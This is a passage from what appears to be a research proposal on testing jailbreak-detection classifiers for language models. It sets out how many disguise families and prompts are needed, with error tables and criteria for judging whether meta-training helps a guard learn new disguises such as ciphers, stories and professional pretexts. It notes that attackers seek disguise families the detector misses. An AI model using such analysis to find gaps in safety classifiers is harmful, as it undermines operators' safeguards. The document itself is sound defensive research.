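where r is the average recall within a family. The results of Tehabsim and colleagues give a realistic value for s. At a false-positive rate of about 5%, MTK's recall on Llama 3 averaged 74% and had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across the twelve families.

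| Families | Prompts per family | Standard error of average recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 9.1 points |
| 10 | 5,000 | 8.9 points |
| 40 | 50 | 4.5 points |

Using four times as many families halves the error, while using a hundred times as many prompts barely changes it. Tehabsim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own results, whose error bars cover only the families they tested.

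The calculation for 50 prompts also applies to whole families of disguises. If the detector handles all five newer families, the share of future families that defeat it could still be as high as 45%. If it handles 20 out of 20, the limit falls to 14%. Both figures assume that future disguises resemble a random sample of the tested ones, but attackers have good reason to look for exceptions.

Comparing two detectors is easier than estimating how well either will do on future disguises, because the experimenter can test both on the same families. If meta-training made no difference, each detector would be equally likely to win on any given family. The meta-trained guard would then have a 2% chance of winning on at least 15 of 20 families, and a 6% chance of winning on at least 14. For comparably strong evidence from the five newer groups, it would need to win on all of them, which has a 3%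 chance. These figures are approximate because the training runs share much of their data.

### What would count for and against meta-training

The experimenter should choose the criteria before seeing any results. A reasonable standard for success is that, with five examples, the meta-trained guard's average recall is at least five percentage points higher than the ordinary guard's, and it beats the ordinary guard on at least 15 of the 20 older groups and all five newer ones. It should do this when both guards also train on generated variants, without flagging more harmless prompts in the new disguise or forgetting more of the old disguises. The advantage should shrink when the examples come from the wrong family. If it doesn't, meta-training has produced a better general detector but not a faster learner. That would still be useful, but the experimenter should then compare it with other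 ways to improve zero-shot detection.

Gains on stories and professional pretexts would count for more than gains on ciphers, for which an operator can often write a decoder.

Several results would count against meta-training. The ordinary guard might perform as well once it trains on generated variants, or the linear classifier might. The meta-trained guard might also catch more harmful prompts only by flagging everything in the new disguise, which would raise its false-positive rate on harmless disguised prompts. If a reasoning model with the same five examples did better, a meta-trained guard would be worth building only where the reasoning model is too slow or expensive.

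If the meta-trained detector has an advantage with one example but loses it by the fifth, the value of that advantage would be harder to judge, because it would depend on how long the operator has to wait for the other four examples.

A small average difference wouldn't show whether meta-training helps. With 25 groups, the experiment could miss a real gain of a few points, especially if meta-training helps with some kinds of disguise and hurts with others. It should still detect a gain large enough to change an operator's choice of method, if the gain appears in most families.
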